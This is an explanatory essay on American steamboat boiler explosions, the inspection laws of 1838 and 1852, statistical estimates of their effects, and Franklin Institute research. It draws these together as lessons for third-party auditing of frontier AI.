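# From Boiler Explosions to Working Inspection, and What It Means for Frontier AI Oversight

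## Steam boilers, steamboats and AI oversight: the background

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam under pressure. American steamboats carried boilers from 1807, when Robert Fulton began running a boat on the Hudson River, and some of the boilers ruptured suddenly. Such an explosion could wreck a boat in seconds and scald or drown the people aboard. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) cites the economist David Denault's count of 2,221 deaths from these explosions in about thirty years up to 1848. Congress passed a safety law in 1838, with little effect. In 1852 it passed a second law, which created a standing inspection service, and explosions then became much rarer.

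Governments face a related problem with the most capable AI systems, which private companies build and whose failures can hurt people outside those companies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders examine AI systems less rigorously than they examine consumer products, company accounts or food supplies. The lessons from steamboat regulation for closing that gap depend on why the second steamboat law did better than the first.

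### How a boiler makes steam

The boiler that became standard on the Mississippi and the Ohio was a long iron drum lying on its side. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes it as about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with riveted wrought-iron walls a quarter of an inch thick. A boat might carry as many as seven side by side. Two wide tubes, called flues, ran the length of each drum through the water. Hot gas from the fire passed under the drum, back through the flues and out through the chimneys, heating the water from outside and within. Steam collected above the water and flowed through a pipe to the engine, where it pushed a piston.

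In an open pot, water boils at 212 degrees Fahrenheit and gets no hotter. In a closed drum, the pressure builds and the boiling point rises with it. At 110 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, water boils at about 344 degrees. If the drum tears open at that point, the pressure drops at once, leaving the water about 130 degrees above its new boiling point, and part of it flashes into steam. Most of an explosion's force comes from this heat stored in the water. Bernhardt equates the energy in one cubic foot of boiling water, at 60 to 70 pounds of pressure, with that in a pound of gunpowder.

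How much pressure a drum can bear depends on its width as well as its walls. The pull on the iron around the circumference is

stress = pressure × radius ÷ thickness of the plate.

At 110 pounds of pressure, the stress in the standard boiler's iron is 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 9,240 pounds per square inch, before any allowance for the rivet holes. A drum half as wide could take twice the pressure with the same plate. Steam presses on the flues from outside, so a weak flue collapses inward. Water keeps the iron it touches close to its own temperature, but iron with fire on one side and only steam on the other can turn red-hot and soften.

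### Why the western boats used high pressure

Boats on the calmer eastern rivers mostly had low-pressure engines, which ran on steam at 4 to 8 pounds per square inch. A condenser cooled the used steam back into water, leaving a partial vacuum on one side of the piston that supplied much of the force. These engines worked well but were massive. A high-pressure engine had no condenser and blew its used steam out. The force on a piston is the pressure times the piston's area, so steam at 100 pounds could produce the same force with a much smaller cylinder. Bernhardt gives 50 to 125 pounds as the usual range on the western rivers at first, and more than 200 by the mid-1850s.

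Those rivers were fast, shallow, and full of sandbars and sunken trees, so a boat had to float in very little water and still make headway against the current. Oliver Evans, a Philadelphia inventor who patented a high-pressure engine in 1804, promoted it for this use. White (2019), in *Blood and Steam*, gives much of the credit for the boats to Henry Shreve, a river captain whose *Washington* of 1816 combined a lighter engine with a flatter hull. Money and trained mechanics were scarce in the West and fuel was plentiful, so it made sense to use an engine that wasted fuel but was cheap to build and easy to repair. The narrow boilers also suited the region. According to an engineer's account in the collection Maritime History of the Great Lakes, they were cheap to buy, could hold high pressure without thick plates, and were easy to clean in muddy water.

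Only 362 of the country's 1,205 steamboats had low-pressure engines, according to a nineteenth-century count in Scientific American's *Low Pressure Engines on the Western Waters*. Nearly all the other boats worked on the western rivers.

The trade that steamboats served grew very fast. Before steam, barges could carry goods cheaply only downstream. Langlois and colleagues measure the growth in person-miles, where one person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile. The total for western steamboats rose from about 50 million in 1825 to nearly 2.8 billion in 1860.

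### The safety fittings

A safety valve is a hole in the top of the boiler with a plug over it, and a weight on a lever holds the plug down. If the hole measures four square inches and the steam should not pass 100 pounds per square inch, the plug has to press down with 400 pounds of force. A 40-pound weight supplies that force if it hangs ten times as far from the hinge as the plug does. Above that pressure, the steam lifts the plug and escapes. An engineer who wanted more power could slide the weight outward or hang something else on the lever. Many did, sometimes for a race and sometimes because a boat that lost headway in a swift current could end up on the rocks. Thomas Haldeman, a steamboat captain and engineer whom Bernhardt quotes, complained in 1830 that scarcely one engineer in twenty could calculate the effect of changing the weight.

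The water gauge shows the water level inside the boiler, while a separate instrument, the steam gauge, measures the pressure. Bernhardt reports that the water in a steamboat boiler typically covered the flues by only an inch, compared with about 14 inches in a locomotive. Engineers at first relied on gauge-cocks, small taps set at different heights, which they opened one after another to see whether water or steam came out. According to Langlois and colleagues, glass tubes that showed the level directly became practical around 1850, once manufacturers had a glass that steam did not cloud.

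A boiler needs a feed pump to replace the water it loses as steam. On early boats the main engine drove this pump, so when the boat stopped at a landing, the pump stopped too, while the fire kept boiling water away. A pump with its own small steam engine, which rivermen called the "doctor," solved this problem and came into wide use in the years just before 1852. Marine Review, a shipping journal, describes a later doctor in which two pumps lifted cold river water into heaters, where exhaust steam warmed it, and two more forced the warm water into the boilers.

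The fusible plug, a last-resort safety device, is a piece of soft alloy set into the boiler's shell or a flue. It melts at a chosen temperature and lets the steam out through the hole. Steam above boiling water has a definite temperature at each pressure, so a plug can set a pressure limit. It should also melt when the water level falls and exposes the metal around it. But a plug works only once, and the boat then has no power until the crew cools the boiler and fits another. Alexander Dallas Bache, a Philadelphia scientist who studied the device in the 1830s, thought losing power could be nearly as dangerous as an explosion if the wind was driving the boat ashore.

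None of these fittings shows whether the shell is sound. An inspector can check the shell with a hydrostatic test, in which he fills the boiler with cold water and pumps in more until the pressure exceeds the working pressure, the highest steam pressure allowed in service. Cold water under pressure stores very little energy, so a weak boiler leaks or cracks without hurting anyone.

### Who owned and ran the boats

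Most steamboats belonged to small partnerships of merchants, boatbuilders and others who knew the river trade. Langlois and colleagues, using figures from the historian Louis Hunter, report that about 19 percent of boats had a single owner in 1830 and 24 percent had five or more. By 1860 the shares were 27 and 14 percent. Companies with limited liability, whose shareholders could lose only what they had invested, were just beginning to appear by then.

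The captain was often one of the owners, and often knew less about steamboats than the men under him. The pilot steered. Keelboat crews had practised piloting on these rivers before steam, and pilots had a good reputation. Engineers ran the boilers and the engine, and had a worse reputation. There were never enough of them, and some had served an apprenticeship of only three months. Owners and newspapers accused them of drunkenness and neglect, though the work was hard on anyone. The machinery might run day and night for days, on a hull that flexed with the river and struck sandbars and snags. Passengers slept and ate directly above the boilers or next to them.

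### The laws in order

State legislatures acted first, as Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts. Congress followed in 1838 with an *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. It amended the act at length in 1852 and passed a longer statute, *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life*, in 1871. An engineering society wrote the code of the 1910s, which dealt with boilers on land.

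| Date | Law or code | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| From 1826 | State laws | Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826; Louisiana, Indiana, Kentucky, Illinois and Wisconsin passed similar laws within about ten years. |
| July 1838 | Act of 1838 | Federal judges named inspectors, boat owners paid them a fee for each inspection, and a burst boiler counted in court as evidence of negligence. |
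| August 1852 | Act of 1852 | Passenger steamers had to meet technical requirements and pass a yearly hydrostatic test; salaried inspectors licensed engineers and pilots under nine supervising inspectors. |
| February 1871 | Act of 1871 | Congress extended the system to nearly all steam vessels, required licences for captains and mates, and gave the supervising inspectors' rules the force of law once the Treasury Secretary approved them. |
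| 1914 | Boiler Code | The American Society of Mechanical Engineers adopted standard rules for building boilers used on land. |

Most of the Act of 1852 took effect on 1 January 1853 at the main western river ports and on 1 March in the rest of the country. The new inspections could therefore have changed nothing before 1853. The nine supervising inspectors met once a year as the Board of Supervising Inspectors to make rules for the local inspectors. Voulgaris, in *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*, traces the Coast Guard's present marine safety work to the same act.

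Two men named Burke appear in this history. Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, studied boiler explosions in 1848. John G. Burke, a historian of technology, wrote the 1966 article "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power," which is still the best-known account of the laws.

### What counts as effective regulation

Regulation counts as effective here if fewer people die per unit of use than would have died without it. For steamboats, the unit is the person-mile. Death counts alone are misleading when traffic is growing. Between 1838 and 1852, travel on the western rivers rose from about 594 million person-miles a year to just over 2 billion, so if the same number of people had died in both years, the risk per person-mile in 1852 would have been less than a third of what it was in 1838.

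It is harder to determine what would have happened without the law. Builders and engineers improve their machines whether or not a law requires it, so a law that takes effect during such improvement will look successful in any simple before-and-after comparison. Langlois and colleagues dealt with this by extending the pre-1852 trend and comparing actual explosions with the number it predicted. Their estimate is only as good as the assumption that the old trend would have continued without the law. Their figures also cover only explosions, leaving out people who died when boats caught fire or hit snags.

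Six conditions come up as explanations of why some safety regulation works and some does not:

- *Known causes*: someone understands why the machine fails.
- *Inspectable rules*: the requirements are definite enough for an inspector to say whether a given machine meets them.
- *Independent inspectors*: the inspector's income does not hang on the goodwill of the owner.
- *Liability*: courts can make the people responsible for a failure pay for it, or send them to prison.
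- *Insurance*: a company that will have to bear the loss checks the machine first.
- *Catastrophe*: a sudden, visible disaster pushes the problem up the political agenda. Political scientists call this a focusing event.

Any of these conditions might be necessary or sufficient for effective regulation. Independent inspectors, for example, are not necessary if there is one clear case of regulation working without them, and not sufficient if there is one of it failing despite them. A condition that is neither necessary nor sufficient can still help. In 1852 Congress changed the rules, the inspectors' pay and the licensing of engineers all at once, so the steamboat case alone cannot show which change made regulation effective. Separating their effects also requires cases from elsewhere in which one condition was present and another was missing.

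### The terms used for AI

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability of its time. Brundage and colleagues include models within a year of the best. The developer is the company that trains the model. For example, Anthropic is the developer of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available to the public in late 2026. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network, and a developer may run it before or after release. A safety framework is the developer's written statement of the risks it tests for and how it will respond to particular results. In a third-party audit, a body outside the company examines the developer's safety claims and practices. Brundage and colleagues want these auditors to interview staff and see non-public material, including training processes and governance records.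 They report that at the start of 2026, most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. Developers that gave outsiders more access usually did so under private contracts, and could influence the timing and scope of the work and whether the results were published.

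## Whether the laws of 1838 and 1852 made steamboats safer

In December 1857 the *Baltimore Sun* published "Interesting Statistics," an item taken from the steamboat inspectors' latest report. The inspectors had accounts of 1,571 deaths in the five years before the Act of 1852, and they counted 315 deaths on the western rivers in the five years after it. They gave the difference as 1,226, but it is 1,256. Mashaw (2008) reprints the figures, including the error, in *Administration and “The Democracy”*, a study of federal administration before the Civil War.

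The fall of four-fifths may be overstated, because the inspectors took the earlier figure from newspapers and the later one from their own investigations. In the late 1850s, when both kinds of count exist, the newspapers' death toll is nearly twice the inspectors'. Mashaw thinks the newspapers almost certainly exaggerated. The inspectors were also reporting on their own success, so some of the gap may be deaths they missed. If the newspapers also reported twice the true number of deaths before 1852, the true number was about 785, and deaths fell by 60 percent.

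Other early counts were also wrong, some too high and others too low. Thomas Haldeman, the steamboat captain, counted 2,563 people killed by explosions between 1818 and 1848, 15 percent more than the corrected total that Bernhardt takes from Denault. But in March 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce reported only four explosions and 39 deaths on the western waters for 1839, while Denault's figures are seven explosions and 74 deaths.

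### Explosions per mile travelled

Denault checked the newspaper accounts and government reports against two directories of vessels, one of which lists American merchant steamers lost up to 1868. He also updated other economic historians' estimates of how far people travelled. Langlois and colleagues combined his death counts and travel estimates into a yearly series for the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. Those rivers accounted for 79 percent of the deaths in Denault's national total.

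Deaths per million person-miles fell from 1.15 in 1830 to 0.04 in 1860, but comparing those two years exaggerates the decline because 1830 was by far the worst year in the series. Grouping the years is fairer. The counts below are Langlois and colleagues' yearly rates multiplied by their travel estimates.

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
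|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 17 | 88 | 0.0379 | 0.196 |
| 1833–37 | 45 | 437 | 0.0226 | 0.220 |
| 1839–43 | 39 | 316 | 0.0100 | 0.081 |
| 1848–52 | 69 | 899 | 0.0081 | 0.106 |
| 1853–57 | 29 | 232 | 0.0023 | 0.019 |
| 1858–60 | 18 | 346 | 0.0022 | 0.042 |

The explosion rate more than halved around the time of the 1838 law, which supposedly failed. Between 1839–43 and 1848–52 the rate fell by only about a fifth, and deaths per person-mile rose because the average explosion killed 13 people instead of eight. Bernhardt cites Denault's explanation that boats were getting larger and more crowded.

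After 1852 the explosion rate dropped by 71 percent. The number of explosions also fell, from 69 to 29, so the improvement does not depend on the travel estimates. Soon after the law took effect, Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* reported only one known accident outside California and Texas that had killed passengers. This fits the series, which has just ten deaths in 1853.

However, the inspectors' count of 1857 ended just before three years in which explosions stayed rare but killed more people than in the previous five. An explosion on the *Col. Crossman* in February 1858 reportedly killed 25 of the 200 passengers, and Scientific American's *Inspectors of Steamboats* suggested that the inspectors might have grown careless. The magazine's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860* reported fewer deaths from explosions than in any earlier year under the law. Denault's figures for the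 western rivers do not support this, since explosions killed 111 people there in 1860, more than in five of the previous seven years. Still, deaths per person-mile from 1853 to 1860 were 74 percent lower than in 1848–52.

Congress passed both laws in unusually deadly years, which also makes the laws look more effective. The years with the most deaths in the series are 1838 (282), 1850 (256) and 1852 (238). An unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one whatever Congress does, which may explain part of the fall in deaths after each law. This tendency cannot easily explain the explosion rates after 1852, because every year from 1853 to 1860 had a lower rate than any year before 1853.

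Boilers were only one of the dangers on a steamboat. Of the 41 western accidents in the Senate committee's list for 1839, 21 involved snags, though the four explosions caused 39 of the 46 deaths. *Troubled Waters* (Paskoff 2007) documents more than 1,200 steamboat wrecks on American waters, while Denault's series has about 290 explosions on the western rivers in 36 years. About 40 percent of the western boats built before 1849 ended in an accident, mostly on snags (Atack 1999, *Quantitative and Qualitative Evidence in the Weaving of Business and Economic History*). In 1860, by Scientific American's figures, steamboat accidents across the country killed 487 people. Explosions killed 138 of them, and collisions killed 308, nearly all of whom were on the *Lady Elgin* on Lake Michigan. The Act of 1852 also had rules against fires and collisions, and the explosion figures cannot show whether those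 rules worked.

### Separating the laws from the trend

To estimate what the laws added, Langlois and colleagues fitted an equation to the yearly rates, in which the explosion rate depends on the passage of time, the average age of the boats, the average number of people aboard, and whether the Act of 1852 was in force:

log(explosion rate) = −18.857 − 0.176 × years + 1.747 × log(age) + 4.129 × log(people aboard) − 1.049 × law

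"Law" is 0 for every year up to 1852 and 1 from 1853 on. Because the equation uses logarithms, its coefficient of −1.049 multiplies the explosion rate by e to the power −1.049, which is 0.35. So with the law in force, the rate was about 65 percent lower than the other terms would predict. In the same equation for deaths, the coefficient is −1.755, which means 83 percent fewer deaths. Both estimates are about three standard errors from zero, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. A second model, designed for counts of events, also gave a significant reduction.

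Langlois and colleagues tried the same kind of variable for the Act of 1838, and it was never statistically significant. They did not print those results, so a reader cannot tell how large an effect would be consistent with the data. The result does not show that the law had no effect, particularly since the rate did fall after 1838 and the early years are erratic. The Senate committee thought in 1840 that the law had contributed "in some degree" to public safety but fell far short. Its evidence was partly beside the point, because about 150 of the roughly 200 deaths it complained of in the past year occurred when the *Lexington* caught fire on Long Island Sound. A better reason to doubt that the 1838 law did much is that the committee knew of inspectors who had certified boats without going aboard.

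To check the result for 1852, the economists repeated the analysis with false dates for the law. With 1848 or 1850, the law's estimated effect was not statistically significant. With 1854 or 1856, it was significant, but less so than with the true date. This is some evidence against the idea that the improvement was well under way before the law.

They extended the pre-1852 trend and predicted 0.00950 explosions per million person-miles for 1853. People travelled about 2,295 million person-miles on the western rivers that year, so that rate would have meant about 22 explosions. There were actually 5, a rate of 0.00218. The gap then narrowed because the predicted rate kept falling while the actual rate levelled off. For 1860, the prediction was about 10 explosions and the actual number was 6.

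The predictions total about 131 explosions over the eight years, compared with 47 in the yearly series. Each explosion in those years killed 12 people on average, so another 84 would have killed about a thousand.

### How far to trust the estimate

The paper is a first draft from 1994, and Mashaw still described it as unpublished in 2008. It has only eight years of data under the new law. It also contains an arithmetical error in its Chow test, which compares how well one equation fits the whole period with how well two separate equations fit the years before and after a break. A large result means that something changed at the break. Langlois and colleagues print 5.31, with 2.71 as the threshold for significance. The figures they give for the errors left by each equation lead to a lower number:

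F = [(7.936 − 5.11) ÷ 4] ÷ [5.11 ÷ 28] ≈ 3.9

This is still above the threshold. But the paper counts 1852 as a year under the new law, although inspections began only in 1853. It also estimates four numbers in its equation for the later period from just nine years of data.

One term in the main equation is also hard to believe.

 

Taken literally, the coefficient on people aboard means that a 10 percent rise in the average load brought 48 percent more explosions per person-mile. When Langlois and colleagues fitted the equation separately to the years on each side of the break, the coefficient was 0.36 before it and −15.0 after it. Loads generally grew over time, so the equation cannot reliably separate the effect of crowding from the effect of time, and its estimate of the law's effect depends on measuring both correctly.

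A cruder method that omits that term gives almost the same answer. The explosion rate fell 19 percent between 1839–43 and 1848–52, periods whose midpoints are nine years apart. If it had kept falling at that pace, it would have reached about 0.0072 per million person-miles in 1853–57. The actual rate was 0.0023, which is 68 percent below that trend.

The harder problem is that the boats were changing at the same time. The doctor pump, the glass water gauge and boiler heads (the flat ends of the drum) made of wrought iron instead of cast iron all came into wide use around 1850. The pump may have mattered most, because the great majority of boiler explosions happened at or near docks, where the older pumps stopped working. Steamboats also wore out quickly. The average boat in the western fleet was between 3.1 and 3.5 years old, so equipment that builders began fitting around 1850 could have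 reached most of the fleet by 1853 or 1854, just as the inspections began.

The equation has no term for how many boats carried each device. Adding one would not fully separate the effect of the new equipment from the effect of the law, because boats carried some of that equipment to comply with the law. It required a steam gauge and an adequate supply of feed water. Inventors took out about 30 patents for steam gauges between 1850 and 1860, and almost none before then.

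### Who deserves the credit

The explosion rate fell by nearly three-quarters between 1825–29 and 1839–43, before Congress intervened effectively. This counts against John G. Burke's 1966 article, which argues that owners left to themselves let people die until public anger and scientific knowledge forced Congress to act. Langlois and colleagues add that the risk was never extraordinary by later standards. The death rate from explosions in 1848–52 was about the same as the American death rate from car accidents in the mid-1940s, although the car figure is per vehicle-mile and covers every kind of crash. Burke's account fits the last years before 1852 better. Deaths nearly tripled between 1839–43 and 1848–52, and deaths per person-mile also rose, so people had reason to think the rivers were becoming more dangerous.

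Mashaw gives most of the credit to administration. On his account, the 1838 law had little effect because no agency enforced it, and the 1852 law worked because inspectors could refuse or withdraw the licences that boats and crews needed. The regressions fit this account, since they found a break in 1853 and none in 1838. In 1856 the inspectors inspected 1,122 steamers and licensed more than 2,500 pilots and nearly 3,000 engineers. Some owners of exempt boats asked for inspections anyway, and some companies with exempt boats would not hire unlicensed engineers. Most of this evidence comes from the supervising inspectors' own annual reports, in which they gave the law generous credit. Mashaw accepts in a footnote that the 1852 Act may only have accelerated an existing trend.

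Richard Pierce, reviewing Mashaw's articles for Jotwell in 2010, went further and credited the new agency with cutting explosions, deaths and property damage by more than 80 percent within three years. In Denault's series, explosions fell by about half, from 42 in 1850–52 to 22 in 1853–55, and deaths fell by 73 percent.

The inspectors probably did not achieve this by keeping boiler pressure down. Bernhardt reports that crews often ignored the legal limit and usually ran their engines at 175 to 200 pounds per square inch. Inspectors were satisfied if they could keep it to 170. Langlois and colleagues think the yearly hydrostatic test was the most important part of the law, but they have no separate estimate of its effect.

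They themselves emphasise the long decline before 1852, which they attribute to craftsmen's small improvements, better-organised ownership and government research. The small improvements are a plausible cause of a gradual decline. The ownership explanation is less convincing. They argue that a boat with one or two owners is easier to supervise than a boat with many, because each owner gains more from the effort. But the share of boats with five or more owners rose from 24 percent in 1830 to 32 percent in 1840, while explosions were becoming much rarer. Ownership became more concentrated only after 1840.

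The dates give little support to Langlois and colleagues' suggestion that government research may have done more for safety than regulation did, and their analysis has no variable for research. The Franklin Institute's 1836 report on why boilers burst had a separate printing of only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it. Edmund Burke's report reached a much larger public in 1849, with 10,000 copies, yet there were 16 explosions in 1850 and 16 more in 1852. Research could still have saved lives by improving the law. According to Mashaw, the bill that the Institute proposed in 1836 contained all the technical provisions that Congress adopted in 1852.

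A sceptical review of Mashaw's book in the Claremont Review of Books makes a more general case against safety agencies. The reviewer argues that progress comes mostly from better technology, which companies seek because killing customers is bad for business. Road deaths per passenger-mile fell about as fast in the three decades before the United States had a highway safety agency as in the four decades after. The steamboat explosion rate, by contrast, fell much faster just after 1852 than in the decade before. In 1840 the Senate committee had also answered the argument about companies' interests, noting that owners ran their boats through agents, who had less to lose and might judge their own work by the dividends.

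The Franklin Institute had finished its experiments 16 years before the steamboat agency existed, so the reviewer is wrong to credit the agency with this useful research. The agency's inspectors examined hulls, lifeboats and fire pumps as well as boilers, and they licensed engineers and pilots after judging their knowledge and experience. The reviewer is therefore also wrong that the agency regulated only boilers and left the operators' training alone.

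The accident figures don't fit well with the view that the system was failing until Congress stepped in, or with the view that accidents declined smoothly and the law made no difference. Nor can they show how much of the drop after 1852 was due to inspectors and how much to new equipment. Comparing passenger steamers with boats that carried no passengers might help. The Act of 1852 covered passenger steamers, while the other boats stayed under the rules of 1838 for many years, though both kinds could buy the same pumps and gauges. Explosions should have fallen much more on the passenger boats if inspection made the difference, and on both kinds if equipment did. Denault's published series does not separate the two kinds of boat, and the comparison would be less clear because some exempt owners asked for inspections or hired licensed engineers.

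## Knowing why the machine fails

The steamboat inspectors who started work in 1853 had specific things to check in a boiler, such as the thickness of the iron, the supply of feed water and whether the shell held in a hydrostatic test. These checks made sense only if weak iron, low water and too much pressure caused boilers to burst. Around 1830, engineers and scientists had not agreed on these causes.

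For regulation, knowing why machines fail means knowing the causes well enough to predict which machines will fail. Someone with this knowledge can compare two boilers that both ran well yesterday, say which is more likely to burst, and name a repair that would make it safer. Knowing only that boilers burst is much less useful. Anyone who read a newspaper in Cincinnati in 1830 knew that, and a count of the dead could show how serious the problem was, but not which boat to avoid.

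Knowing how to build a boiler is not enough either. Mashaw quotes the historian Robert Bruce, who found that American inventors before the Civil War combined mechanical principles they already knew, did no experiments to discover new ones, and counted a machine a success if it ran. When a boiler burst, they could only guess why.

Rivermen had noticed that explosions tended to follow low water in the boiler, but according to Langlois and colleagues they did not know why. An engineer who found the water low could predict from this pattern that an explosion was more likely, but not whether pumping in more water would save the boat. On one popular theory of the time, pumping in more would blow the boat up.

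### The theories of 1830

In January 1829 the editor of the *Journal of the Franklin Institute*, a Philadelphia periodical for mechanics and inventors, wrote that even scientific men disagreed about why boilers exploded. There were several explanations, and each implied a different remedy.

| Explanation | What supposedly happened | Remedy it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The engineer overloaded the safety valve or let the water run low. | Train engineers, and punish careless ones. |
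| Explosive gas | Water split into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler, and the hydrogen exploded. | Keep the iron from overheating; thicker plates would do little. |
| Flashing | Water entering an overheated boiler turned to steam all at once. | Never add water to a boiler that has run low. |
| The safety valve | The valve itself set off the explosion. | Add some other device to release the steam. |
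| Weak metal | The steam was too strong for the iron. | Use better iron and thicker plates, and test them. |

Many people blamed boiler explosions on negligence. Then, in 1830, the steamboat *New Haven* exploded in circumstances that neither negligence nor any other accepted cause could explain. Benjamin Silliman, a Yale professor and founder of a leading scientific journal, concluded that boilers explode because steam is powerful and the materials are weak. This was true of every explosion, so it could not help anyone predict which boiler would burst next. Alexander Dallas Bache, the Philadelphia scientist who studied fusible plugs, suspected the safety valve. Mashaw notes that Bache got the idea by analogy with the flashing theory, which was itself a conjecture.

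### The Franklin Institute's experiments

The Franklin Institute, founded in 1824, gave science lectures to working mechanics and awarded prizes for inventions. In 1827 it offered a silver medal for a way to make boilers less likely to explode, but nobody won it. According to Invention & Technology, William Keating, one of the founders, asked the managers in May 1830 to investigate explosions. They appointed a committee of 17, which included Bache and the locomotive builder Matthias Baldwin. The Institute had just spent heavily on waterpower experiments and could not afford more, so the committee planned to send questionnaires instead.

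The House of Representatives had meanwhile asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to report on the same problem. Ingham hired two investigators, but steamboat owners and officers refused to help them. In late August he read about the Institute's work in a newspaper and offered it money. Bache sent him a list of experiments that would cost about $1,500, and the government approved the sum in October. Historians regard it as the first federal grant for scientific research.

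The committee drew up twelve research projects and divided the work between two groups. One group studied steam and explosions, using two small boilers. The first boiler was a glass cylinder 14 inches long and 8 inches across, with brass ends, thermometers in the water and the steam, and a gauge whose reading the experimenters could compare with the true water level. The second was iron, 3 feet long and 1 foot across, and sat in a brick furnace.

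To test the flashing theory, the experimenters injected water into a boiler full of very hot steam. The pressure fell, and it fell further as they added more water. The water absorbed a great deal of heat from the steam as it boiled, and the steam lost more pressure by cooling than it gained from the new vapour. The experimenters also found that water did not split into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler, which refuted the gas theory.

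Other experiments showed that copper and iron with no water against them grew weaker as they repeatedly heated and cooled. This gave a reason for the link rivermen had noticed between low water and explosions.

French law required fusible plugs on steamboats, so the group tested those too. Steam pressure could squeeze some of the ingredients out of the alloy, changing its composition and making the plug unreliable. Bache solved this by enclosing the alloy in a metal tube that shielded it from the pressure but still let heat reach it.

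In some experiments, the group burst boilers in an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia. Western steamboat men believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. The experimenters let the pressure build gradually, and the boilers still exploded violently. Mashaw considers this perhaps the most important finding.

The second group, under the chemist and inventor Walter Johnson, measured how heat affected the strength of cast iron, wrought iron, cast steel and copper. Nobody in the United States had done systematic work of this kind, so Johnson had to design his own machines. The report on explosions reached the House in 1836 and the report on materials in 1837.

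### What an inspector could now predict

If a slow rise in pressure can burst a boiler, there is no need to look for a mysterious surge. The boiler bursts when the stress in the metal exceeds what the metal can bear, and both can be estimated beforehand. The standard western boiler had plates a quarter of an inch thick, and steam at 110 pounds put a stress of 9,240 pounds per square inch on them. If rust eats half the thickness away, the stress doubles:

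110 × 21 ÷ 0.125 = 18,480 pounds per square inch

The steam gauge would read the same as before, so an engineer watching only the gauge would see nothing wrong. An inspector could tell that this boiler was in more danger than its neighbour by measuring the plate.

The finding also gave a sound basis to the hydrostatic test, in which the pressure rises slowly. If explosions came only from sudden surges, a boiler could pass the test and still blow up on its next trip. The test leaves out heat, so it cannot show what will happen when the water runs low and the iron turns red-hot. Johnson's measurements covered that case.

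The experiments were limited because the iron test boiler held roughly a hundredth as much as one on a large western boat, and the experimenters burst only a few boilers. The experiments also did not clear the engineers of blame. Mashaw writes that they disproved every explanation he lists, including negligence, but Invention & Technology reports that the Institute upheld the common belief that careless or incompetent engineers caused many explosions. Negligence and weak metal are compatible causes, because when an engineer lets the water fall, the exposed iron weakens and ordinary pressure can burst the boiler.

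### Sixteen years of neglect

Bache wrote a 48-page general report for Congress, with a further 247 pages of technical findings, and attached a draft law in twenty sections. The draft limited the metals builders could use, set a minimum thickness for plates and required a hydrostatic test at three times the normal pressure. Congress omitted nearly all of the draft from the law it passed in 1838. That law required inspectors to certify that boilers were "fit for use" and left them to decide what that meant.

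Its only detailed rule for running the boiler required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped. Ten years later Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, reported that opening the valve by hand might in some circumstances cause an explosion. This was close to Bache's old suspicion, which Mashaw counts among the theories the experiments had disproved.

Uncertainty about causes had earlier made legislators cautious. In 1832, while the experiments were still going on, a House committee considering a steamboat bill doubted that Congress knew enough to specify how boats should be built. It still drafted a bill that required a hydrostatic test every three months and required engineers to keep the feed pump running when a boat stopped, but it did not press for the bill, which died. By 1838 Congress had the Institute's answers but did not use them, so lack of knowledge cannot explain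 why that year's law was weak.

Foreign examples were available too. France had regulated steam boilers since 1823, and the Institute's journal published translations of the French rules in 1831 and 1832. Mashaw considers those rules technically better than the ones Congress adopted in 1852.

The findings spread slowly among the people who ran the boats, few of whom saw the Institute's report. Edmund Burke's 1849 report, which was printed much more widely, included long extracts from it. Langlois and colleagues call that year arguably a watershed in popular understanding of steam. The print run of 10,000 is weak evidence for this, because Congress had printed as many copies of a Treasury report on steamboat accidents in 1838, and confusion about the causes continued. In 1852 the engineer Alfred Guthrie still described the gas theory in a petition to Congress.

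By 1848, inventors had patented more than 400 safety devices for steam engines. The Senate, evidently hoping for a technical solution, asked Edmund Burke whether changes to patent law would reduce explosions. He surveyed the devices and replied that none was foolproof and that patent law would not help. He thought the main danger lay outside the machinery, and he recommended training engineers and licensing them after a strict examination. A country could thus have many safety devices and still have few people who understood why boilers burst.

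Nearly 900 people died in explosions on the western rivers between 1848 and 1852, more than a decade after the Institute published its results. Knowing the causes was not enough for effective regulation. It is less clear how much the knowledge helped once Congress acted. Mashaw cites one historian, R. John Brockmann, who denies that the experiments had any substantial influence on the laws. But salaried inspectors with the wrong theory would have checked the wrong things. If they had believed that explosive gas was the cause, they would have had no reason to pump boilers full of cold water.

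### Learning from each explosion

Experiments can show how a boiler might burst, but learning how boilers burst in ordinary use requires examining the wreckage. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022), a short history of pressure vessels, describes many decades of largely empirical progress from the mid-nineteenth century on, with designers and operators learning from accidents.

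The Act of 1852 made learning from failures part of the inspectors' job. Engineers and pilots had to report any defect they knew of or risk losing their licences. Local inspectors investigated accidents and could make witnesses testify under oath. They reported their findings to the supervising inspectors, who published a yearly account of the accidents in each district and their causes. The supervisors also made rules for the service, so they could act on what they had learned, though Congress ignored much of their advice.

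Britain was bad at finding out why boilers on land exploded. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980) gives 209 recorded deaths from these explosions in the 1840s and 710 in the 1860s, although some of the increase came from better records. The only official investigation was the coroner's inquest, in which a local jury decided how someone had died. If an explosion killed nobody, there was no inquest.

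William Fairbairn, an eminent engineer who often gave evidence at inquests, told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that juries almost always returned a verdict of "accidental death." The jurors did not understand boilers, and he thought most of the witnesses knew even less. He accepted that the verdict might often be legally correct, but it was usually wrong as engineering, because it ended the inquiry, and boiler owners took it as permission to keep neglecting their boilers.

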